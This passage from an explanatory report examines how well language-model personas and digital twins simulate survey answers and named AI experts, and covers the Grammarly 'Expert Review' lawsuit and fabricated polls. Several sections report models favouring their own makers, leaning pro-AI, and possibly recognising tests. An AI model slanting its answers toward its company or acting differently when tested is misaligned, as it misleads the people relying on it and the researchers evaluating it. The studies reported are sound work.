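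*Stereotyping* describes the twins' reliance on demographics. Their answers were only 0.132 away from those of twins given only the person's demographics. In a study of hidden fees and surcharges, conservatives supported regulation less than liberals did, but the twins exaggerated liberals' support. On their own, the distances slightly overstate the problem. People's answers contain some randomness that no forecast could match, so two reasonable forecasts of the same person will often be closer to each other than to the person's actual answers.

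Twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. The researchers call this *representation bias* and suspect that more of the training text comes from such people. A company that tests a service on twins could therefore get less accurate results for its poorer customers.

The *ideological bias* was partly a more positive view of other people. Twins were more likely than their humans to believe that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for better health care. They were also more favourable to technology. They objected less to employers using algorithms in hiring and were less bothered by online advertising that tracks people. When judging the creativity of ideas whose source they knew, people marked down ideas from AI, while twins marked down ideas from humans.

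Peng and colleagues say the twins generally treat technology as "a safe tool under the control of humans". Some of their evidence is weaker than the rest, such as the twins' lower estimates of time spent on Netflix and TikTok, which could just as well be poor guesses about people's habits. But the results on hiring and advertising compare opinions directly, and they matter to anyone who uses twins to find out whether the public will accept an automated system, because the twins would make opposition look weaker than it is.

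The last distortion is *hyper-rationality*. The twins' answers showed far more knowledge of how fees work than people's did, and the twins more often chose the textbook answer. They sometimes showed human biases, but mainly ones that researchers have written about. A well-known example is the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option. On organ donation, the subject of a famous 2003 paper, the twins showed a strong default effect and the participants showed none. In a less familiar scenario about green energy, only the participants showed the effect. The twins seem to have reproduced published findings instead of predicting the participants' answers.

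### Why the two studies disagree

In the latest version of their paper, Park and colleagues repeat several of the Columbia tests and get better results. Their twins built from interviews and surveys matched the person's answer 73% of the time and the answer of a model without personal information 64% of the time. For twins built from demographics, the figures were 61% and 75%. The twins with richer data also agreed with the person slightly more often than with the demographic stereotype. Their answers had 87% of the spread of people's answers, compared with 70% for demographic twins, and their accuracy varied no more by education and income than people's own consistency did. Across eight measures of distortion, the richer data typically closed about half of the gap between demographic twins and people.

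The model probably isn't the main reason for the difference, although Claude Opus 5.5 is much newer than the GPT-4.1 used at Columbia. On the General Social Survey, Opus 5.5 was about four points more accurate than GPT-4o, and the gap was nearly the same whether the models had only demographics or all the data about each person. Personal data therefore helped the older model almost as much.

The choice of questions is a more likely explanation. The General Social Survey asks about long-standing attitudes and the facts of people's lives, which a life-story interview often covers. Twins built from survey answers usually had the person's answers to closely related questions. In a check on 100 participants with GPT-4o, removing the whole block of related questions lowered the accuracy of these twins from 64% to 60%. GPT-4o scored about 56% with demographics alone, so the twins lost about half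 of their advantage over that baseline. The Columbia twins usually had no closely related answers to draw on, because most of the new studies asked about situations that the 500 questions had not covered.

The interview study had a similar failure. No participant said in their interview how they would play the money games, and the personal data did not help predict it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys, 0.27 with demographics and 0.28 for a rule that predicts the average for everyone. The personal data did not make the twins less hyper-rational in these games either. The two studies therefore largely agree on tasks unlike anything in the twins' data.

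The Columbia study is the more pessimistic of the two, yet its twins score higher. Dividing their accuracy of 0.748 by the 0.82 for people's own consistency gives 91%, though random answers would get 77% on the same measure. The 91% is higher than the interview study's 85% because the Columbia score gives credit for near misses, while the interview study counts only exact matches. The Columbia study's pessimism comes from comparing the twins with simpler predictions and from testing whether they could tell people apart on each question.

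In a smaller study, researchers at MIT and elsewhere interviewed 54 people about health care, public surveillance and housing, and used the results to build a test called HugAgent. According to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese news report, the best model was right about people's current beliefs 77.6% of the time. When asked how the same people would respond to a changed situation, the best model was right 68.6% of the time, compared with 85.7% for people's own consistency.

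Interviews helped here too, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on the new situations from 39.8% to 63.1%. But longer interviews did not reliably help further, and one model got slightly worse as it received more of the conversation. A person can explain at length why they support a policy without mentioning what would make them drop it. On health care, GPT-4o was good at predicting which way people would move if they changed their minds (88.9%) but poor at predicting whether they would change them at all (49.4%).

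## What goes wrong when the question is about AI itself?

People's answers to questions about AI are difficult to simulate for several reasons. Opinion can shift after a model's training cut-off, the date its training data ends. Pollsters have never asked many of these questions, and a lot of people have no settled view to predict. The company that trained the model also has a financial interest in what the public thinks of AI.

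### Views that move or haven't formed

In June 2026, 52% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. A simulation that reproduced the 2021 figure would now be 15 points off. Further shifts may be sudden. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of several countries, compares opinion on AI to opinion on nuclear energy, where preferences about regulation have responded strongly to prominent events.

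Looking up recent information helps only partly. Verasight's THESEUS simulation did worst on a question about a military strike that happened after its model, GPT-5.4, was trained. To correct for this, Morris and colleagues asked a model to research each topic and estimate the national percentages, then shifted all the personas' probabilities until the simulated total was halfway to that estimate. This improved accuracy, especially on difficult questions about recent events.

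With Pew's figures, averaging a simulation stuck at 37% with the new 52% found by a search would produce 44.5%, which is 7.5 points too low. Using the search figure alone for the national result would remove the error, but the personas would then add only the differences between groups. A search also can't provide a figure if nobody has polled the question.

Many people also hold views that seem to conflict. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77.3% of respondents agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots, and 69.6% agreed that they felt worried about the potential risks. The two shares add up to 146.9%, so at least 46.9% agreed with both statements.

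Simulated respondents tend to be too consistent, as in the European and American comparisons described earlier. If a simulation made everyone either an enthusiast or a worrier, but never both, the two shares could total at most 100%, so at least one would be 23 points or more too low.

Some people have no opinion about AI yet. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (Kennedy, 2025) describes a Pew survey about seven situations in which people learn that AI was involved in something, such as a song or a news article. Reactions leaned negative, but many people expressed no opinion either way. Models often give too few "no opinion" answers.

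Opinion on AI regulation depends on whether people think the policy is adequate, which most personas don't specify. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that political ideology influenced support for legal regulation largely through this judgement. Ideology also mattered more among people who saw AI as a risk than among those who saw it as an opportunity. A persona that gives only a person's party leaves out both their judgement of the policy and their view of AI.

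### The people who write about AI

A model learns what people think about AI mostly from published text, and the people who publish on the subject are not typical of the public. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared 330 members of the American public with the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential figures in AI. A third of the influencers held top executive posts, and 11% were billionaires. The public sample was representative in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning, and its members entered their hopes and fears on an interactive website.

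The public feared losing control of AI and saw only a few benefits, while the influencers emphasised regulation and saw many. Academics, younger influencers and influencers who weren't billionaires held views closer to the public's.

Influencers who were women or people of colour often held different views on AI from women and people of colour in the general public. This is a particular problem for personas because a model prompted to answer as a Black woman may draw on what Black women have published about AI, and many of those writers will be researchers or campaigners. Their views could be a poor guide to what Black women in general would tell a pollster.

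Part of the gap probably comes from how Moreira and colleagues collected the views. The influencers' views came from interviews about their work, while the public answered direct questions about hopes and fears. An official who regulates AI will talk about regulation in an interview, even if she also fears losing control of the technology.

Government policy is also an unreliable guide to public opinion, so a model that inferred Americans' opinions from American policy would get them wrong. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people across the surveyed countries tended to prefer safety to innovation and public authority to self-regulation by companies. The American approach, which emphasises innovation and leaves much to the market, matched these preferences least well, even among American respondents.

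### What 420 developers said

Software developers should be easier to simulate than most people, because they write so much online and some of them build the models. *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?* (Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos, 2026) tested this with an earlier survey of 420 developers, designers and coders in Silicon Valley. The survey had 25 questions about ethics, politics and work, many of which, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had asked before. They asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and a model called Incredible for 420 completed surveys each. The simulation took about a day, compared with about four months for the human survey.

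The models did well on age, sex and party, and on questions where the developers' answers matched common beliefs about Silicon Valley. They did badly on the findings that had surprised the researchers.

| Finding | Real developers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Would build a feature that restricts freedom if their company pressed them | 74% | About 30% |
| Social media developers who see political bias put into products | 89% | Lower |
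| Developers of products meant to support democracy who say these undermine it | 68% | Lower |
| Political group least concerned about ethics | Centrists | Centrists appear as the voice of reason |

The models made much the same mistakes. DeepSeek also repeated answers word for word on the harder questions, and the researchers dropped it from the later analysis. The other four contradicted the human survey on every surprising finding.

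Overall, the models' answers resembled one another more than they resembled people's real answers. Models trained on similar text can share a mistake, so a company that surveys several models and gets similar results might wrongly take the agreement as confirmation. If every model's estimate of willingness to comply is 30%, their average is also 30%, which is 44 points too low. In a survey of 420 people, chance would usually shift the result by no more than about four points.

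The test has weaknesses. The researchers focused on findings that contradicted conventional wisdom, where a model that has learned conventional wisdom is most likely to fail, so the results don't show how accurate the models are on a typical question. They also didn't write a separate persona for each respondent. When ChatGPT gave them the option of random answers or likely patterns, they chose likely patterns, which may have made the answers more conventional.

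The working draft also contradicts itself. It reports that no more than half of any model's simulated developers said the chief executive's values shape products, compared with 81% of real developers. Later it states that a similar figure was 75% or more for every model. It also reports that willingness to comply was roughly 30% for every model, but elsewhere describes the models' answers on ethics as varying dramatically. The models may therefore have agreed less closely than the headline finding suggests.

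### Do models favour AI?

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) asked 11 models for ranked suggestions on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what kind of business to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. There is no known correct rate to compare this with, so the researchers also asked for estimates they could check against official records.

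The models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by 10.2%, although the AI jobs in the matched pairs paid only 2.7% more. The models also overestimated how many degrees and certificates AI programmes award, by about 28% more than for similar computing programmes, which makes a general bias toward technology a less likely explanation. All 11 models showed a bias toward AI in both comparisons.

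These are factual mistakes, and a model could make them while still correctly predicting that a voter is worried about AI. A survey-based study by Bojic and colleagues, which Trabelsi and colleagues cite, is more relevant to opinions. It found that models express more positive attitudes than people do toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as humans.

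Some models also favour the company that made them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models rated how favourable each reply was. The researchers calculated how much more favourable each company's models were about that company than about the others, adjusting for differences in how bad the stories were and how favourable the models were in general. On this measure, 0 means no favouritism, and 1 means entirely favourable replies about the model's own company and entirely unfavourable ones about the rest.

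The figure was 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. On the raters' five-point scale, these range from about 0.6 of a point for xAI to 0.14 for OpenAI. Finke and Casper found no evidence of favouritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

The experiment doesn't show why the models are partial. A company might train its models to protect its reputation, or it might make them partial by accident, for example by including its employees' writing in the training data. In all four companies with a significant effect, the newest model was the least partial. This could be an improvement, but newer models may also be better at recognising a test.

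Favouritism doesn't appear in every situation. In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a social media post that tagged an AI company and estimated the probability that language models would lead to AGI by 2035. Tagging OpenAI made no difference to the estimates of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, gave a probability about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google.

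A pollster who wants to simulate trust in OpenAI can reduce the effect of favouritism by using models from several companies. That won't remove a general lean toward AI, because all the models Trabelsi and colleagues tested share it.

### Does the lean survive a persona?

None of these experiments gave the models personas, so they don't show how a model would answer questions about AI when given one. The closest evidence is about technology more broadly. The digital twins in the Columbia studies were more favourable to technology than the people they represented, even though the prompts contained hundreds of each person's own answers. In every model, most of the simulated Silicon Valley developers answered positively when asked whether technology is good for democracy, while the real developers were much more concerned.

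A model's answers can therefore still favour technology when it is given a persona. It is reasonable to suspect that they also still favour AI, but these studies don't measure that. To test it properly, researchers would ask a model the same questions about AI with and without a persona and compare both sets of answers with people's answers.

The human data that researchers use to build or correct a simulation may also lean in favour of AI. Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Panels*, asked 1,201 people in Germany whether they would join a survey panel that combines human answers with AI-generated ones. The 69% who said they were likely to join averaged 3.63 on a scale of attitudes to AI, where higher is more favourable, compared with 3.13 for those who said they were unlikely to. If the remaining 31% all belonged to the unlikely group, a panel of only the likely joiners would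 average about 0.15 points higher than the full sample. A model trained on that panel's answers could learn to overstate public support for AI.

### Predicting views on chatbots from views on pets

The Collective Intelligence Project has designed a test for simulated opinion that uses real answers about AI. The answers come from its Global Dialogues, online discussions in which people consider tradeoffs and disagreements before giving their views. In 2025, the project held six rounds with more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries, according to its annual review, *Democracy and AI*.

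Some of the results would be hard to guess. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, reports that 56.6% of participants trusted AI chatbots, but only 34.6% trusted AI companies. A model that predicted equal trust in AI companies and their chatbots would get at least one of these figures badly wrong. Nearly one in five participants considered a romantic relationship with an AI acceptable.

*The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, the project's announcement of the test, explains the method with an example. The prompt describes a group, such as young urban women in the United States, and reports how its members answered earlier questions. In the example, 70% find emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable, and 40% are neutral about bonds with fictional characters. The model must then predict what share of the group would give each answer about emotional bonds with AI chatbots.

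Neither earlier answer settles the new question. The prediction depends on whether the model treats a chatbot as more like a pet or a character in a novel, and the model may well be a chatbot itself.

A sample prediction in the announcement begins with 50% "completely acceptable" and 30% "somewhat acceptable". The table completes that prediction and compares it with real answers, using invented figures for the rest.

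| Answer | Predicted | Real | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely acceptable | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Somewhat acceptable | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| Neutral | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| Somewhat unacceptable | 6% | 15% | 9 points |
| Completely unacceptable | 4% | 15% | 11 points |

The mean absolute error is 14 points. Predicting 20% for every answer would give an error of 4 points here, so a model's score should always appear next to the score of a simple guess. Another aim of the project is to find out whether a model's predictions improve when it is given new information about a group, and whether it is equally accurate for all groups.

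The framework tests simulation under fairly good conditions because the prompt includes answers from the target survey, the only information that reliably helped in Lee and colleagues' tests. A company that knows only its customers' age and region would probably see larger errors.

The real answers also have limits as a benchmark. One set of questions had about 1,020 respondents across 70 countries, or roughly 15 per country, so a single round may include only a handful of young urban American women. If there are ten, each woman's answer can change the group's result by ten percentage points. Participants have also just spent time discussing AI, so their answers may differ from those of people polled by phone at home.

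Even overall figures can differ greatly between similar questions. Agnew reports that 37% of people thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. In *Democracy and AI*, 58% agreed with a similar statement about local elected representatives. Differences in wording, timing or participants could explain the 21-point gap, and a simulation can match both figures only if it responds to whatever caused the gap.

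The project piloted the framework, made it available on its model-testing platform, Weval, and planned a public leaderboard. But neither the announcement nor the review gives a score for any model, so the framework doesn't yet provide evidence about how well models predict opinion on AI. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, helps fund the project, and Anthropic and OpenAI are partners, so the project has ties to companies whose models it would rank.

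### How few direct comparisons exist

Very few published studies compare simulated and real answers on AI's risks, its regulation or its effect on jobs. The life-story personas described earlier answered Pew questions about possible uses of AI, but the Wasserstein distance measures only the size of an error, so it can't show whether the personas were too positive about AI. Morris and Leff's single question about AI and jobs produced one of their largest errors.

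In *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 impersonated Americans to produce 800 sets of answers to a questionnaire about trust in language models. Each persona specified how much the person trusted language models, so the exercise can help show whether the questionnaire detects a stated level of trust, but it can't predict how much Americans trust these systems.

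Simulated answers about AI regulation can be checked against real ones. Respondents in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* strongly supported regulating AI, but their preference for safety over innovation was weakest in China and India. A good simulation would have to reproduce both the strong support and this difference between countries.

Some simulations include questions about a future nobody has experienced. *Persona Generators* (2026), a paper on creating varied personas, has a questionnaire set in 2035, after AGI has begun to replace workers. One item is about whether the persona is angry that their skills became obsolete so quickly. A researcher could ask real people to imagine the same situation, but their answers would only show how people in 2026 expect to feel.

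## Can a persona speak for a named expert on AI?

If a persona of a named expert gives a wrong answer, it misrepresents someone readers can identify, and there are no other answers to offset the error. In a simulated sample of 1,000 people, by contrast, one persona with the wrong opinion shifts the result by a tenth of a percentage point, and an opposite error elsewhere may cancel it.

Named-person personas are also harder to test than digital twins. The Columbia researchers could put new questions to the people their twins represented, but a well-known AI researcher or executive has usually not agreed to take part in a study. Without asking the expert, the persona's builder can check only those answers that are already in the public record, where readers could look them up themselves.

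### Opinions missing from the record

When asked what an expert thinks of a new bill, a model will often answer even if the expert has never mentioned the bill, relying on little more than the expert's reputation.

Gaps in the record of experts' views are common. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for the research organisation FAR AI, partly because many opinions in the field "exist only in people's heads" and in lunchtime conversations. The interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024, so they are an outdated guide to these experts' views, but they still show how experts handle an unfamiliar question.

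McLean asked about "human-level AI", defined as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. Participants often said they preferred another definition or found another question more interesting, and answered that instead. Daniel Filan said that such a system could arrive in the next ten years and that it would be "pretty weird" if it took more than a hundred, but that exact numbers wouldn't add much. A persona told to reply with one option from a list cannot give an answer like that.

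A model may also assume that an expert holds the view their field is known for. Outsiders tend to associate AI safety with the fear that an AI system will pursue its own goals and seize control. Seven of McLean's participants accepted this story to some degree, and two explicitly disagreed with it. The others took no clear position, in some cases because the subject never came up. McLean had expected less opposition to the field's standard views. If a model attributed the takeover story to all nine people who took a position, a survey of the group would overstate their agreement. The error would be more serious if the answers were published under their names, because two people would appear to believe something they reject.

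A persona can correctly predict that an expert would say "yes" and still misrepresent the expert's view. Seven participants said, roughly, that the first human-level AI would resemble the language models of the time. Two of them thought researchers should concentrate on that possibility however likely it was, because such models were already available to study. A persona that reported their answer only as a forecast would omit this reasoning.

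The counts don't show how common each view was in the field. McLean chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, which probably increased the disagreement. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential organisation that many participants criticised. Still, the interviews show that you can't tell what someone thinks about an AI takeover just from knowing that they work on AI safety.

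### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

Experts also change their minds, and a persona built from their earlier writing will keep giving the old view. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, is a useful example because he has published several dated forecasts.

In a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Patel argued that language models lacked *continual learning*, the ability to improve at a job through practice, as human employees do. Patel was willing to take an even bet that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a human. Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expected AGI "in the next decade or two".

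Patel (2026) announced a much shorter forecast on 13 November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel now thinks that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The reasons included AI's rapid progress in mathematics and evidence that it was already speeding up research at the leading companies.

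The table compares what a persona built from the two 2025 essays would say with Patel's own position in November 2026.

| Question | Persona built from the 2025 essays | Patel in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI be able to do nearly all knowledge work? | In the next decade or two | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Could AI that cannot yet learn as people do automate the research that leads to AGI? | Very implausible | Yes |
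| Can today's AI replace a human video editor? | No | No |

The first row understates the change. In December 2025, Patel defined AGI as AI that could automate 95% of knowledge work jobs. The November forecast gives an earlier date for a higher standard, AI as good as the best experts in every field.

The last row shows why spot checks can mislead. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published eleven days after the November essay, Patel still says that AI is worse than humans at almost everything and "can't be my video editor". Someone who tested the persona on what AI can do today would find it accurate, and might then trust its outdated forecast.

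A model whose training ended before November 2026 cannot reflect the change unless someone supplies the new essay. Retrieval can supply it but usually ignores dates, so it may also return the older essays, which have had longer to spread. In March 2026, the June 2025 essay was first in the list of top posts on the Dwarkesh Podcast's site, with 1,454 likes, and the next three had at most 919 each. The Limitless Podcast also has a summary of an earlier interview in which Patel gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040.

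Telling the persona about the mathematical breakthroughs, without the new essay, might not have helped. In a December 2025 essay, Patel argued that models kept passing tests that had once seemed sufficient for AGI, yet still couldn't do most people's jobs. Patel expected this to continue, and expected to say in 2030 that AI had made a lot of progress but was "not at AGI yet". A persona faithful to that essay could easily have treated the mathematics as another of these tests. Patel instead took it as a preview of what would happen in AI research.

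Patel therefore misjudged how Patel's own opinion would develop, and a model with only the published essays is unlikely to do reliably better. GPT-4o was also poor at predicting whether people would change their minds about health care in the HugAgent study described earlier. The 2025 essays can support an accurate statement of what Patel thought in 2025, as long as the answer gives that date.

### Famous opinions without their qualifications

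A persona could easily turn Patel into a firm sceptic because his June 2025 essay is titled *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. But in it he described his probability distributions as "super wide" and called superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 2028 "a totally plausible outcome". An even bet on 2032 also leaves a 50% chance that the change comes sooner. One reader, who had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, commented that their timelines and Patel's "aren't that different".

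The researcher Ege Erdil has a similar reputation for expecting AGI to take a long time. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* lists an earlier podcast appearance by Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu under the title "AGI is still 30 years away". According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), by November 2026 Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. A persona of Erdil that dismissed the possibility of superintelligence this decade would badly misrepresent him. A change of mind may explain part of the gap between the title and these figures, but a title also leaves out most of what a forecaster believes.

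A persona can also easily drop the conditions attached to an expert's estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of an estimate by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It gives a one-in-three chance that, within a year, there could be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, "absent any slowing down". If someone thinks there is a 40% chance of a slowdown that would rule this out, the overall chance is one-third of 60%, or 20%. A persona that gave Christiano's figure without the condition would be answering a different question. It could also easily turn "could have" such a system into a prediction that the system will overthrow the government.

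Studies have found over-determination in simulated survey respondents, and it could produce the same kinds of error in a persona of a named expert. Those studies did not test public figures, so they can't show how often this happens.

### Telling Daniel Dennett from an imitation

In the best-known test of a named-person persona, Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett (*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, 2023). They asked Dennett ten questions, collected four answers to each from the model, and had 425 people try to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

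The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer from among the model's 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. If the experts guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise his answer, they recognised it about 39% of the time (39% plus a fifth of the remaining 61% is about 51%). On two of the ten questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

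The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. The other 98 participants did a slightly different task. They had to tell the model's responses from those of "an actual human philosopher", and they did little better than chance. Most people who read an interview with a simulated expert will have less information than any of these groups, because they won't see the real answer next to the imitation.

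The experiment measured whether the answers were plausible, like the comparison of human and GPT-3 word lists described earlier. To measure accuracy, someone would have to ask the imitated person which of the model's answers they endorse.

GPT-3 is now very old, and current models can probably imitate a philosopher more convincingly. That would make the imitation harder to detect, but not necessarily make its opinions more accurate. *From Text to Discovery*, a June 2026 review of language models in research, still relies on the GPT-3 experiment when discussing whether models can imitate individual philosophers.

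### Grammarly's "Expert Review"

In August 2025, the writing software Grammarly began selling feedback under the names of real people. A subscriber paying $12 a month could upload a text, and the software would choose well-known people with relevant expertise, such as the novelist Stephen King or the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. The people it used included the investigative journalist Julia Angwin, whose *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes how the tool worked.

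The software first told the user that it was "applying ideas from" Angwin and showed a short biography. It then placed comments under her name, such as "Sharpen the opening", next to passages in the text. Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as "inspired" by her, and a button for inserting an example into the text.

The tool also used the names of dead authors, including bell hooks. None of the people listed appear to have been asked for permission, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* (2026). Angwin learned she was listed from an article by another journalist, who had found his own name in the tool.

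Grammarly stated in a disclaimer, quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, that references to experts were "for informational purposes only" and did not indicate any affiliation or endorsement. Its parent company, Superhuman, also argued that the experts appeared "because their published works are publicly available", according to *Grammarly faces class action over AI expert review feature* (2026).

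That defence addresses neither of the main complaints. Anyone may read Angwin's articles and describe her style, but this doesn't show that she would recommend a particular edit. It also doesn't give a company permission to sell a service under her name.

LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over "Expert Review" AI Feature* (2026) quotes Angwin saying that the edits under her name "were making the sentences worse, more complex". In one example, the tool suggested a sentence asking whether Meta was "quietly leveraging this intimate information", which she called clunky and unspecific. She was suing the company, so she had an interest in finding fault, but she is also the best judge of what she would have advised.

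Many of the comments she objected to could have come from any editor. John Kaag, a philosophy professor at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that Grammarly used the names to make its feedback "feel more credible". Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, said the tool drew on publicly available information from other companies' language models, which doesn't show how much of each expert's own work went into the advice.

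Superhuman initially let people opt out, but a commenter on Language Log pointed out that they had no way to check whether the tool was using their names. On 11 March 2026, Mehrotra announced that the company was disabling the feature. He acknowledged "valid critical feedback" from experts who felt misrepresented, apologised, and said that few people had used the tool. He promised a redesign that would give experts control over whether and how the tool represented them.

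### Angwin v. Superhuman Platform

Angwin filed her lawsuit the same day, after the announcement, according to Mehrotra. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name appeared in Expert Review without their consent, a group she estimates at hundreds of people or more.

Angwin's case rests mainly on the *right of publicity*, a person's right to control the commercial use of their name and likeness. The New York law cited in the complaint requires a company to get written consent before using a living person's name for advertising or trade. Under California's common law, she has to show that Superhuman used her identity to its advantage without her consent, and that this harmed her. She also claims that the company unjustly enriched itself. She wrote in *The New York Times* that at least 25 states have similar publicity laws.

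Mehrotra says the claims are "without merit". Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists the case before Judge John G. Koeltl in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. No ruling or settlement appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

The wording "inspired by" may matter to the outcome. J.W. Brewer, a commenter on Language Log, argued that the phrase conventionally signals that the named person has not authorised something. Brewer also thought that a company could lawfully edit documents by the rules in Strunk and White's style guide and say so, because the authors don't own the rules. Another commenter replied that Grammarly had attached specific advice to specific people.

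That distinction is also useful for personas of AI experts. If a program reports what Patel predicted in November 2026, readers can check the report against a published essay. They have no such source for Patel's opinion of a bill that Patel has never discussed, even if the program's answer is "inspired by" everything Patel has written.

Other disputes involve more than names. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports on a proposed class action in which Isbell and several other musicians accuse the AI music company Suno of exploiting their "identifying attributes".

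### Consent, accuracy and legitimate imitation

Kaag consented, under contract, to the company Rebind making a chatbot of him. He spent 30 hours recording his thoughts and answers to questions about Henry David Thoreau's *Walden*. The chatbot quotes this commentary word for word in its conversations, with attribution. This largely avoids invented positions, but limits the chatbot to subjects he has already discussed. Kaag has a stake in this approach, but his example shows that a company can build such a product with the expert's cooperation.

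Consent and accuracy are separate requirements. Even if Patel had approved a persona in December 2025, its forecasts would have been wrong by the following November. Superhuman would still have been selling Angwin's name without permission if Expert Review had given the same advice as she would have. An expert who has agreed to a persona can at least correct or withdraw it when their views change.

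Imitation also has legitimate uses that don't require anyone to mistake it for the real person. Participants in the Dennett experiment knew that a model had written most of the answers, since their task was to find the one Dennett wrote. Researchers could study outdated personas just as openly, by building one from Patel's 2025 essays and measuring how far its forecasts differ from Patel's current ones. The publicity laws in Angwin's complaint concern advertising and trade, so such research seems much further from their purpose than a paid editing service does.

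A critic might use a persona to explore what an expert's argument implies, for example by asking how someone who opposes all AI regulation would respond to a serious accident. The persona's reply could suggest an objection worth making. But it isn't evidence of what the expert believes, so the critic still has to quote the expert's own words.

Parody deliberately exaggerates a person's best-known view, and such exaggeration is one of the faults that make a persona unreliable. Parody depends on the audience recognising the exaggeration. When a reader of Language Log asked whether non-commercial imitations should also have limits, the linguist Mark Liberman raised satire as a counterpoint. The reader's worry is still reasonable, because a false statement of a researcher's views can mislead people even if nobody makes money from it. A parody could also mislead people if it were shared without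 its context, for example as a screenshot during a debate on an AI bill.

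## How should simulated answers be flagged?

In August 2026, a company called Median Strategies published polls of three American races. One showed Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, leading her challenger by about 12 points. Bass posted it as evidence that her campaign was "gaining momentum", and the California Post reported it. A few days later, the company admitted to the *Los Angeles Times* that it had invented the results.

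The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) said in a statement on 19 August that the responses were "simply made up" and that nobody had answered any questions. At least one news outlet, a candidate and some online polling aggregators (sites that collect and average polls) had shared the responses.

It isn't clear what part AI played in this case. Rothschild (2026), in *Synthetic everything is warping America*, treats it as part of an "AI-enabled" flood of fabricated content, but doesn't report that a model produced the numbers. A 21-year-old graduate told *The Guardian* that he had created the company by himself. Berkemeyer, in *Meet The Fraud Pollster Who Boosted Socialist With Fake Stats*, adds that he did so "with artificial intelligence", which could mean anything from designing the website to inventing the percentages. Nothing published so far shows that a model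 answered questions as personas.

Median's poll of Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley, who won by half a point. Readers had no way to tell whether the figure came from a simulation or a very bad poll of real people, since either could have produced it.

### Fake pollsters who answered questions

The major aggregators excluded Median's polls. According to ABC News' *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (2026), *The New York Times* and the aggregator FiftyPlusOne asked the company for basic information and got no reply. Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, warned at the time that Median "could have come up with plausible answers".

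The company Wedgewood Polls appeared in June. When FiftyPlusOne asked about its background, it named its leaders and gave details of its funding. It also answered questions from *The New York Times* about its sampling and weighting. *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026) reports that the *Times* went on to cite about 15 of its polls. On 20 October, Wedgewood admitted that it had fabricated nearly all its data.

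Both companies called their work an experiment. Greenwood (2026) reports in *'It's Misinformation'* that Wedgewood's affected at least one candidate. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, said that her fundraising "dried up" after a Wedgewood poll in late June put her in single digits, and that reporters began asking whether she would quit. She withdrew before the primary. Other factors may have contributed to her withdrawal, but donors and reporters were reacting to a number that did not measure voters' opinions.

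Disclosure rules can help when an organisation runs a simulation openly but describes it badly, though they can't stop people who are determined to lie.

### A simulation reported as a poll

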